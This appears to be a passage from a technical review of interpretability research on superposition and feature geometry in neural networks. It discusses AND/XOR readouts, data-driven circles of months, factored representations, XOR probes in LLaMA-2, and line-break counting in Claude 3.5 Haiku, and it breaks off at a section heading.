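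The weights into each neuron took only two values, in no apparent pattern. Typical values were 0.1, for about three quarters of the features, and −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron therefore reads every feature. For any two features a and b, the neurons fall into four groups according to the weights they give to a and b. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, their responses are:

| a, b | A: both weights 0.1 | B: only a has 0.1 | C: only b has 0.1 | D: both −0.25 |
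|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout 4(A − B − C + D) gives a AND b exactly. Another readout of the same neurons, (20/3)(B + C) − (40/3)D, gives a XOR b. Other active features disturb individual neurons, but the readout averages over the many neurons in each group.

The constructed universal-AND network described earlier connects each neuron to only a small share of the features. The trained circuit has more noise in each neuron but averages over many more neurons. An approximate analysis in *Compressed Computation* finds that the trained circuit's error variance scales as k²/m. The construction's variance scales as roughly k/√m, up to logarithmic factors, which is larger when the layer is large (high m) and few features are active (low k). These rates omit constants,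 so they don't establish which circuit is better at 1,000 neurons. Weight decay also favors spreading the weights out.

The network had ten neurons for each input, so it didn't need the overlap to store the inputs. The overlap didn't depend on a shortage of neurons for the outputs either, because the network kept the dense circuit even with 4,950 hidden neurons, enough for one per AND. This is among the clearest examples of a trained network that mixes features in a way that makes nonlinear functions readable.

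Training may not have been needed to create the mixing. When the first layer stayed frozen at random weights, the trained readout followed a similar pattern, and learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Most of the readability may therefore be a generic effect of random ReLU neurons. The experiment also has no unneeded ANDs for comparison. A run without weight decay would help show whether the network spreads its weights because this improves the ANDs or because weight decay favours it.

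The circuit also depends on sparsity. When about ten or more features were active, training began to produce worse solutions, especially when the network had no more neurons than features. Some networks returned about 0.4(a + b) for each pair, which is linear and needs no mixing. Others left the first layer near its starting weights and relied on the readout.

### Formulas built from chosen ANDs

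Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks that needed to compute only some of the possible ANDs. In their introductory example, 16 binary inputs form eight pairs, and the single output should be true if both inputs in at least one pair are on. The hidden layer has 16 neurons.

Sorting the inputs by pair and the neurons by the sign of their output weight reveals a pattern in trained weights that otherwise look disordered. The two inputs of a pair have almost identical weights to each neuron whose output weight is positive. For example, the paired inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights to the same six neurons. Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons a feature channel. Each neuron in a channel has a negative bias, so it responds strongly only when both inputs are on. Each neuron also belongs to several channels.

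Inputs from different pairs also share some neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 both had positive weights in two of the six neurons, so turning them on together produced a weaker false signal. Neurons with negative output weights help cancel this signal. They tend to give the two inputs of a pair weights of opposite sign, so they respond when only one is on, much like an XOR, and their response counts as evidence against a complete pair.

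The pattern is regular enough to recover the formula from the weights. For each input, Adler and colleagues looked for the other input whose incoming weights, ignoring signs, correlated most closely with its own. With enough training data, this almost always identified all the pairs.

The inputs within a pair share neurons because the network has to combine them, as the readout account predicts. Storage is a poor explanation for this overlap, because the network has only one output and doesn't have to preserve all 16 inputs. The channels of different pairs also overlap, although eight of the 16 neurons would have been enough to compute the eight ANDs separately. Adler and colleagues hypothesize, but don't test, that many more solutions have overlapping channels than separate ones, so training is more likely to find one with overlap. The overlap between channels would then be an accident of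 training that serves neither storage nor readout.

A larger experiment used formulas with 2 to 64 ANDs of four inputs each, drawn from 32 inputs, and hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With four ANDs and 64 neurons, about 14 of the neurons with positive output weights also had positive weights from all four inputs of a given AND. Matrices with random signs would produce about two such neurons, so the channels are unlikely to be a chance pattern.

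A layer has limited room for such channels. In a layer of 32 neurons, about 16 have positive output weights, and each of these has positive weights from about half of the 32 inputs, enough for four ANDs of four inputs each. (If all its weights were positive, a neuron couldn't tell whether four inputs belonged to one AND or to several.) This gives about 64 places, or two for each of 32 ANDs. For all three layer sizes, errors began to appear roughly when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons.

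Adler and colleagues therefore say they don't really achieve superposition in this experiment. The networks share neurons among outputs, but they don't reliably compute more ANDs than they have neurons. Formulas with two-input ANDs allow many more ANDs, because their channels take up less room. The post *Computation in superposition* studies a similar task, recognising valid pairs of first and last names, and compares a handcrafted network with a trained one. The trained network partly uses the same mechanism as the handcrafted one.

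The main missing control is for the training data. Half of the examples made the formula true, so inputs within an AND were on together more often than other inputs. Changing the formula therefore also changes the data, and either change could affect the weights. Elhage and colleagues found that features that often occur together take perpendicular directions when a network has to reproduce them, whereas the weights here are nearly identical. That makes the data an unlikely explanation, but their networks had a different architecture and a different loss. Training a network of the same shape to reproduce these inputs, on the same examples, would show directly how much of the pattern comes from the ANDs.

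## Checking whether the training data alone explains the geometry

Adler and colleagues changed the training data whenever they changed the formula, so the arrangement of features may depend on which ones tend to occur together in the data, regardless of what the later layers require. This possibility raises doubt about both accounts.

### Order that packing doesn't explain

The Apollo Research post on SAE feature geometry, which pointed to the ordered circle of weekdays, supports its argument with a thought experiment. One researcher describes every feature in a layer to another, including which inputs activate it. The second researcher builds a copy of the layer but places the features along random, nearly perpendicular directions. The same features are active on the same inputs, but the post argues that the copy contains less information and that a network could do less with it. The post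 also cites UMAP plots, which show high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. Plots of SAE latents show rich groupings of related features, whereas random directions would produce a plot with no structure.

The first researcher could hand over the exact directions, but a huge table of numbers doesn't count as an explanation in the post. The post leaves open whether a table of correlations between features would count. This matters a lot because if the directions simply follow the correlations, someone could reconstruct the arrangement from the training text without knowing what the network computes.

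Ordered shapes may also be less common than the examples suggest. One of the researchers who found the circles commented under the post that only the weekdays and the months looked clearly interesting among about 2,000 clusters of latents from the language model Mistral-7B. He added that better methods might find more.

### Overlap that helps reconstruction

When features are independent, interference between them is an error, and the toy models pack features into shapes that keep it small. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, shows that interference can help when features are correlated.

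Take two words that always occur together, and store both in one neuron with a weight of 0.71 each. When the words are present, the neuron's activation is 1.41, and the readout for each word returns 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. Half of that is the word's own signal and half is interference from the other word. The network reconstructs both exactly and doesn't need a ReLU. (If one word ever appears alone, both readouts return 0.5.)

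The general case works the same way. Suppose all the lists of feature values that occur in the data lie in an m-dimensional subspace. A linear autoencoder of width m can then reconstruct every list exactly, and the interference in the readout of feature i is

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j=(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,f_i .$$

Because $w_i$ has length less than one, part of the signal is missing, and the other features supply exactly that part. Real text fits this description only approximately, so some harmful interference remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of it.

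Short feature directions also incur a smaller weight decay penalty. In the ideal case above, the squared weights sum to m, compared with about d if every feature direction has length one. For 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, the sums are 1,000 and about 10,000. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay and a narrow layer make even networks with a ReLU more likely to use the correlations.

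They define two kinds of superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder recovers it to within the stated tolerance, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder does. The two features that shared a neuron with opposite signs are in nonlinear superposition, because only the ReLU decoder recovered them well. Linear superposition on a large scale depends on correlations between features, because if the features are uncorrelated, the R² of the best linear readouts can't average more than m/d, which is 0.1 for d = 10,000 features in m = 1,000 dimensions.

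*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) includes co-occurrence in its measure of interference. For binary features with directions of length one, the measure multiplies each cosine by the probability that both features are active, so overlap between features that never occur together counts as zero. This is a useful correction to the Gram matrix, but it leaves out the false reading that an active feature can cause for an absent one, such as the 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon.

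### From 12 artificial months to 10,000 words

Prieto and colleagues first generated 12 binary features that behave like months. For each sample they picked a point on the calendar and made the features near it more likely to be on. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, a ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a linear autoencoder did. With six to ten, the ReLU autoencoder formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. The data stayed the same throughout, so only the number of dimensions determined the arrangement.

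They then took realistic correlations from Wikipedia. Each of the 10,000 ground-truth features records whether a particular common word occurs in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. An autoencoder of the kind used by Elhage and colleagues had to compress and reconstruct these features, and no later layer used the result.

Both patterns in the Apollo post appeared. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle when the researchers plotted their feature directions along the two axes of greatest variation. "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months in which they usually occur. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by topic. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. On a second collection of web text, the weekdays also formed an ordered circle.

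The arrangement of the months includes more than the visible circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, which would hardly be possible with only two dimensions for 12 words that appear in many combinations. As the network grew wider, the months became nearly perpendicular and their circle disappeared. Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their order at widths where the months had lost theirs.

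Constructive interference also doesn't replace the older, nonlinear kind of superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, and with an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition. So most of the words the network stored reasonably well still depended on the ReLU. It presumably reconstructed most of the other 5,405 words too poorly to count.

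The word "Beatles" shows both mechanisms. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it, but on real passages its R² was above 0.5. Other words in the passage improved its reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading. A probe for such a word could therefore score well on ordinary text while relying mostly on the surrounding words.

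A map with clear topic clusters can mislead for a similar reason. Words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered by topic because the network represented them along directions they shared with related words. A reader might conclude from the map that the layer represents these words well, when it has stored little beyond their general topic.

These results support a revised storage account, in which the overlap still comes from a shortage of dimensions and fades as the layer widens, but the network doesn't always keep feature directions as far apart as possible. They also undermine the inference that a meaningful order among the directions matters for computation, since the same order appears in a network that only has to reconstruct its input. They don't support the readout account, because the activations are exactly Wf and overlap alone can't make a nonlinear function of the words linearly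 readable.

### Why the circle survives deletion

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically for word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They assumed that how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. The main axes of variation are then a sine and a cosine of position in the year, which together trace a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so by the same argument they form an open curve. The predicted shapes matched those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

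To test whether co-occurrence between months causes the circle, Karkada and colleagues removed every entry for a pair of months from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) The table still contained information about the order in the months' co-occurrences with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

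So if an experimenter removes the correlations among the months and still finds a circle, the result doesn't show that computation produced the circle. The shuffling control described earlier is stronger because it breaks each feature's correlations with all other features.

Karkada and colleagues also stress that language models use such shapes, for example to work out which month comes five months after November. Training data can therefore arrange the months in a circle that later layers use, so explaining where the arrangement came from doesn't establish what it does.

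### Circles and maps without correlations

Prieto and colleagues also trained two networks on data whose inputs had no correlations to copy. One network added two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The other was given two of the 1,000 largest US cities and trained to predict which of eight compass directions one lay in from the other. Each pair appeared at most once, so the data didn't associate any number or city with another.

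The numbers still formed circles, and the cities formed a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, because the position along a direction gives a quantity such as latitude. The features in the Wikipedia experiment are presence-coding, since they record whether a word is there. To check that the networks used the values, the researchers removed different parts of the embeddings:

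| Part of the embeddings kept | Accuracy on compass directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions, so the networks clearly depended on them.

The task shaped the geometry in both cases, as expected under the readout account, but modular addition supports that account more strongly than the compass task does. Arranging numbers in a circle makes the sine and cosine of each number's position linearly readable, and these nonlinear functions of the number help with modular addition. The compass task needs only differences between coordinates, so the layer doesn't have to mix latitude with longitude. Neither case requires superposition, because a layer can hold two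 coordinates in two perpendicular directions.

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an observed shape matches the way features occur together in the training data. A mismatch is evidence that the shape reflects values the task requires. A match is evidence that it reflects correlations in the data, but this result is less informative because the model may also need the shape for computation. For weekdays in a language model, for example, both the text and any calendar arithmetic would favour the same circular order.

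### Joint and factored codes

The training data can also have hidden parts that a network must infer. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by several hidden processes, called factors, that run in parallel. The network receives a single stream of tokens and isn't told that several processes produced it.

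Their smallest worked example has two factors. Each has two hidden states and emits a 0 or a 1 at every step. The token is A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. A factor in state 1 always emits a 1, then either stays or moves to state 2. A factor in state 2 either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to state 1. To predict the next token, an observer needs p, the probability that the first factor is in state 1, and q, the same probability for the second. If each choice between staying and moving has even odds, the probabilities after a few tokens are:

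| Tokens so far | p | q | Both in state 1 (pq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A, D, C | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A, D, C, D | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

A factored code stores p and q along two perpendicular directions. A joint code stores the probabilities of all four combinations of states. These probabilities add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A linear readout can obtain p, q and pq from them. When p and q are each 0 or 1, the factored code gives the square from the XOR example and the joint code gives the tetrahedron. The probability that exactly one factor is in state 1 is p + q − 2pq, which is linearly readable from the joint code but not from the factored one.

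The joint code therefore has the advantage that high-dimensional codes have according to the readout account. But for N factors that each have a three-dimensional state space, it uses 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, whereas the factored code uses 2N. If the factors are independent, the extra dimensions add no information, since p and q already determine pq.

### Five factors in about ten dimensions

The main experiment used five independent factors. Three of them each had three hidden states and emitted one of three symbols. The other two each emitted one of four symbols and came from a process that a single quantum bit can simulate but no finite set of ordinary hidden states can. An observer's knowledge of each factor varies in two dimensions. Combining the symbols gave 432 tokens, and the two codes would need 10 and 242 dimensions.

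Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the final layer's activations. A joint code would need 135. The transformer started at about 100 and ended at 11. Its layers were only 120 neurons wide, too narrow for the full joint code, but networks 480 neurons wide gave similar results. Recurrent networks, an older type of sequence model, also came much closer to the factored code than to the joint one, though some used more dimensions than the transformer.

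To test whether the factors had separate directions, the researchers varied one factor at a time while holding the others fixed. The five factors separately needed a total of 14 dimensions, while all of the data together needed 12. If the factors had shared many directions, the total of the separate counts would have been much larger than 12. Their directions were therefore close to perpendicular, but not exactly perpendicular.

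Within a factor's own subspace, the activations for sequences that lead to similar predictions lie close together. This makes them overlap even though most of the layer's dimensions are almost unused, so a lack of space can't explain the overlap.

The storage account fits the main result well, because the joint code would store nothing extra and the factors had enough room not to overlap. The result also counts against the idea that networks mix all their variables by default. It is much weaker evidence against selective mixing, because the task gave the network no reason to combine factors.

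That may seem surprising, since the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols. But a transformer's last layer outputs a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The correct score is the logarithm of the probability, up to a constant, and for independent factors

$$\log P(\text{token})=\sum_{n=1}^{5}\log P_n(\text{symbol}_n).$$

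Each term depends on only one factor. If two symbols have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, their logarithms are −1.61 and −0.69, which add up to −2.30. The exponential turns this sum into 0.1, the product of the two probabilities. Softmax does this multiplication after the last layer, so the layer doesn't have to make a product of two factors linearly readable.

A better test of the readout account would keep the same sequences and add an output that depends nonlinearly on a chosen pair of factors. A joint code for two of these factors has eight dimensions instead of four. The readout account predicts that some of the four extra dimensions will appear for the chosen pair but not for other pairs.

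Such a test should also measure the products directly, because counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance can miss them. In the earlier example with responses a, b and 0.2ab, the third neuron accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance when a and b are independent and balanced, yet it makes XOR linearly readable.

### When the factors aren't independent

Factors can influence each other and still allow a lossless factored code. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a chain in which the behaviour of each later factor depended on symbols from earlier ones. An observer who knows the tokens also knows those symbols, so they can still track each factor separately. The trained network again used about ten dimensions.

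Random errors in the tokens break this separation. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the last token was genuine. If it was genuine, two factors are both certainly in state 1. If it was random, each is in state 1 with probability one half, independently of the other. Then p and q are both 0.75, and their product is 0.5625. The true probability that both are in state 1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. A factored code cannot represent this difference, so it makes worse predictions.

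The researchers replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens with random ones. At every noise level, the network's representation shrank to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. It later used more dimensions, but with up to 5% noise the final arrangement was almost the same as without noise. Even at 50% noise, the final arrangement resembled the factored code more than the joint one.

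Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, meaning that training favours factored codes even when they make predictions less accurate. A simpler possibility is that the separate factors account for most of what the network can predict, and networks learn the most useful patterns first. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learn simple correlations between tokens before complex ones. Under either explanation, the early factored stage comes partly from how networks learn, so the final geometry can depend on how long training lasts.

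The later growth isn't evidence for the readout account, even though it looks like a move towards the joint code. With noisy tokens, the value 0.625 can't be computed from p and q, so the extra dimensions hold new information that the network needs for its predictions. Dimensions for products would serve only readout just when the factors are independent, and in the experiment with independent factors, any such products accounted for very little of the variance.

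## Testing language models, where the features are unknown

Nobody can list all of a language model's features in advance, but researchers can write inputs in which a few chosen properties vary independently and check whether the model makes combinations of those properties linearly readable. They need further experiments to show that the model uses such a combination, or that its feature directions are arranged to make it linearly readable.

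### XORs with no evident use

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that a language model that represents two features linearly may also represent their XOR linearly, even if it has no obvious reason to use the XOR. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks ran an experiment to refute this idea, which he thought absurd, but concluded that Shah was right.

His data were about 1,500 statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input then had three yes-or-no properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He ran the inputs through LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and took the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. He fitted linear probes to 80% of the inputs and tested them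 on the rest.

The probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was perfect or nearly perfect. A probe with access to only the two properties could have reached at most 75%, by getting three of the four equally common combinations right. Marks found the same in every variation he tried, including one that used two unrelated words at the end of a random text.

The activations have 5,120 dimensions, and there were only about 2,400 training inputs. By Cover's formula, a linear readout can generally split that few points into any two groups, so only the accuracy on the other 600 inputs is informative.

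At least one of these XORs was useful to the model. The XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true" is whether the city is in the named country, which the model has to compute to determine whether the statement is true. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning, so that result is more surprising.

The pattern can't extend to combinations of every size. One commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that a model needs about $2^{n/2}$ dimensions to make the XOR of every subset of n features linearly readable. With 5,120 dimensions, it can do this for at most 24 features.

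Marks also saw a conflict with how often probes work on new kinds of input. If a, b and their XOR had perpendicular directions of equal strength, a probe trained to detect a using only inputs where b is 0 would fail on inputs where b is 1, much like the decoder in the earlier example with responses a, b and εab when ε = 1. But Marks's probe for truth, trained on Alice's statements, worked well on Bob's.

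This is probably because the XOR direction is weak. "Not" appeared along the first principal component of the activations (the direction in which they vary most) and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth component onwards. This corresponds to a small ε, which keeps XOR readable without doing much harm to generalization.

### Explanations for the readable XORs

The model might compute such XORs because they are useful. Shah pointed out that a model could need to combine other features with "not". Another commenter suggested that early layers compute many combinations in advance because they have no information about which ones later layers will use. This is close to the explanation neuroscientists give for very high-dimensional codes. If the commenter is right, penalizing dense activity during training should make the unneeded XORs disappear.

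Marks leaned towards a different explanation, in which the XOR is incidental. Many other features are useful for a model to compute, and some may correlate slightly with a AND b, beyond their correlation with a or b alone. A probe with thousands of weights can add up these slight correlations. He wasn't satisfied with this either, because near-perfect accuracy would require many such features or a few strongly correlated ones.

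A third proposal was that the XOR is a by-product of interference, because the model computes feature $a$ slightly differently when feature $b$ is present. For example, an attention head, the part of a transformer that fetches information from earlier tokens, has a fixed total of attention, so a head that fetches both "Alice" and "not" will give each of them less when both occur. In the notation of the ten-feature experiment, this makes $w_{ab}$, the additional change when both features are present, nonzero. XOR is linearly readable if $w_{ab}$ isn't a linear combination of $w_a$ and $w_b$ and is large enough compared with the noise. Almost any nonlinear step will produce some $w_{ab}$, whether or not a later layer reads it.

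As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the sizes of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR no longer scored above 75%. This result is consistent with the proof that random layers make ANDs readable, because the proof assumes a wide enough layer and few active features. In a commenter's simulation with ten random ReLU networks, XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

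The control makes it unlikely that the architecture alone produced the XORs, but it doesn't favour any of the three explanations, because all of them depend on trained weights. Another commenter objected that a shuffled model is a poor comparison, since nobody would expect it to form representations useful for many tasks.

Informal attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. One researcher added "Alice" or "Bob" to 100,000 Amazon reviews and tested the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment in an unnamed model. Separate probes for the name and the sentiment exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe never exceeded 75%. Another commenter reported that XOR probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. So some models make some apparently useless XORs readable, which makes a successful XOR probe weak evidence that a model mixes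 features for later layers to use.

### Directions that later layers treat differently

Changing the activations and observing the effects downstream gives more direct evidence of use. Hänni and colleagues' theory predicts that a network computing in superposition must keep removing interference while preserving the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

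The researchers rotated the activation vector after an early layer, usually the second, towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Small changes have little effect, a phenomenon known as an activation plateau. The plateau "breaks" at the angle where the downstream effect passes a threshold.

If later layers treat feature directions specially, a mixture of two features should need a larger rotation to break the plateau than either feature does alone. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the breaking angles for two perpendicular directions, and α the angle for a mixture with proportions cos φ and sin φ. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

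$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1 .$$

If p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse and the original pair has no special status. In a plane, an ellipse has only one most sensitive axis, so it can't single out all five arrows of a pentagon. More generally, a response with p = 2 can't single out more directions than the layer has dimensions. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large a push, measured by sin α, as either direction alone. This shows how large the effects are in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model:

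| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers made 33 of these, for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. Random differences come from the same procedure applied to unrelated prompts, which makes them the strictest control. MELBO searches for directions with a large downstream effect. Its result is the least convincing of the three candidates, because its interval almost reaches 2 and the method already selects for sensitivity.

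The effect is small but consistent. For contrastive directions, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all six models and many changes to the procedure. It fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones. They also tested a toy network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from 4 to 16 times as many known features. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The language model values are therefore what would be expected if the contrastive directions only roughly match the real features.

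The plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness that training produces, or the network may tend to push unusual activations back towards a curved surface on which normal ones lie. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report that, in preliminary work, they searched for directions with a high exponent and found some that don't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

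The result also doesn't show whether superposition serves storage or readout. The toy network produces a high exponent even though it only has to return its inputs without the noise. A model that only preserved stored features by removing small interference could also produce one. The experiment does suggest that later layers respond more to certain directions than to mixtures of them, which a probe can't show.

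### Counting characters to the end of a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a case in which the needed combination is known. They looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the length of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. "Tin" fits, but "aluminum" doesn't.

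The model represents the character count along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. Neighbouring counts have similar directions, but the inner product becomes negative as the counts get further apart, then positive again. A simulation with 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere produced the same pattern when each point attracted its close neighbours and repelled the rest. So a shortage of dimensions can explain this part of the overlap.

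The curve also makes a calculation possible. One attention head compares the current count with the width of earlier lines. As a simplified picture, place count i at angle $\theta_i$ on a circle and line width k at angle $\theta_k$. If the head rotates one of them by δ before taking the inner product, the result is

$$\cos(\theta_i-\theta_k+\delta),$$

which peaks when the count is a certain distance short of the width. For a fixed width, this is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the count, so it is a linear readout. But it rises and then falls as the count increases, which no weighted sum of the count itself can do. If the model stored both quantities as single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising.

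Here a real language model does what the readout account describes. In the model's activations, the directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the head's transformation, the best-matching pairs have a cosine of almost 1, and in these pairs the count is slightly below the width. Several heads with different offsets work together, because one head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

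The model's final decision about whether to break the line supports the readout account less than it might seem to. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues say this makes the decision linearly separable. A separating plane they calculated from average activations had an AUC of 0.91 on real text, meaning it ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

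However, the word fits if i − j is at least zero, where i is the number of remaining characters and j is the length of the word. This difference is a weighted sum of i and j, so the decision doesn't require nonlinear mixing. It doesn't require perpendicular directions either. Suppose i and j each have one direction of length one, the cosine between the two directions is c, and each dimension has independent noise with variance σ². The best readout of i − j then has a noise variance of 2σ²/(1 − c), which is 4σ² for c = 0.5, 2σ² for perpendicular directions and σ² for opposite ones. Opposite directions would therefore be best if the model needed only this decision, but perpendicular directions keep both quantities separately readable, as in a factored code.

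Gurnee and colleagues showed that the model uses these quantities. Removing the six-dimensional count subspace from an early layer made predictions much worse mainly when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line, as did a similar replacement in the two-dimensional subspace for remaining characters. These interventions changed the values of the quantities but not the angle between their representations, so they don't test whether the near-perpendicular arrangement matters.

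### Whether separately trained models agree

If a particular arrangement is important for computation, separately trained models might be expected to share it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* shows why models with the same features can nevertheless look different. Common similarity measures applied to raw activations depend on the Gram matrices of the two models. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the similarity is approximately

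$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}G^{A}_{ij}G^{B}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(G^{A}_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(G^{B}_{ij})^2}} .$$

Two networks can store the same four features equally well, each as two antipodal pairs, and still have a similarity of 4/8, or 0.5. This happens if one pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. For independent random directions, the similarity is about m/(m + d), where m is the number of dimensions and d the number of features, so two layers with 1,000 dimensions and the same 10,000 features would score about 0.09. Two models that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair has more features per dimension.

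The paper also compares pairs of networks trained on the same artificial data from different random starting weights. Their raw activations became less similar as the layers became narrower, but the recovered features still matched almost perfectly until the layers were too narrow to store them. When features are independent, many arrangements store them about equally well, and the training data don't determine which one a network learns. In pretrained vision and language models, autoencoder latents were also more similar between models than raw activations were, which is consistent with superposition.

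Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, found more agreement. They used sparse autoencoders for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, to look for pairs of latents with overlapping directions but unrelated meanings, judged from descriptions written by another language model. Many similar pairs appeared in both models, such as a latent for locations paired with one for data types in programming languages. In these small models, pushing the activations along one latent's direction made words associated with the other more likely. The overlap would produce this effect if later layers respond to the second direction.

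More surprisingly, the pattern carried over to larger models. Gong and colleagues took snippets of text linked to latents that interfere with a target in both small models, and put them in front of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B. They then measured how often words of the target type entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. For locations, numbers and science, this happened 0.3 to 6 percentage points more often than with random text. In two of these nine comparisons, text linked to weaker interference worked better than text linked to strong interference. For several other types of target, the transfer wasn't clear.

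Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in language models is not random. This is consistent with the first paper, which mostly studies independent features, whereas the features of real text are correlated. Correlated words share directions even in a network that only reconstructs its input, so models trained on similar text could learn similar overlaps even if no computation requires them.

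Gong and colleagues' follow-up fits this explanation. They had language models examine 459,229 shared pairs that overlapped strongly but had dissimilar descriptions, and at least one of the two judges found a plausible connection for 27.7% of them. In a separate test, a language model compared strongly overlapping pairs with weakly overlapping pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the strongly overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers suggest that one pair, involving Beethoven and frustration, often appears together in text because of the composer's deafness, which would be a correlation in the training data.

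Their regressions control for how similar the two descriptions are, but words with unrelated meanings can still occur together often. A better control would be to measure how often the two latents are active in the same passages and test whether this predicts their overlap. One could also train two copies of a model on texts with different correlations. If the same unrelated pairs overlapped in both, shared data would be a less convincing explanation.

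### What an intervention would have to show

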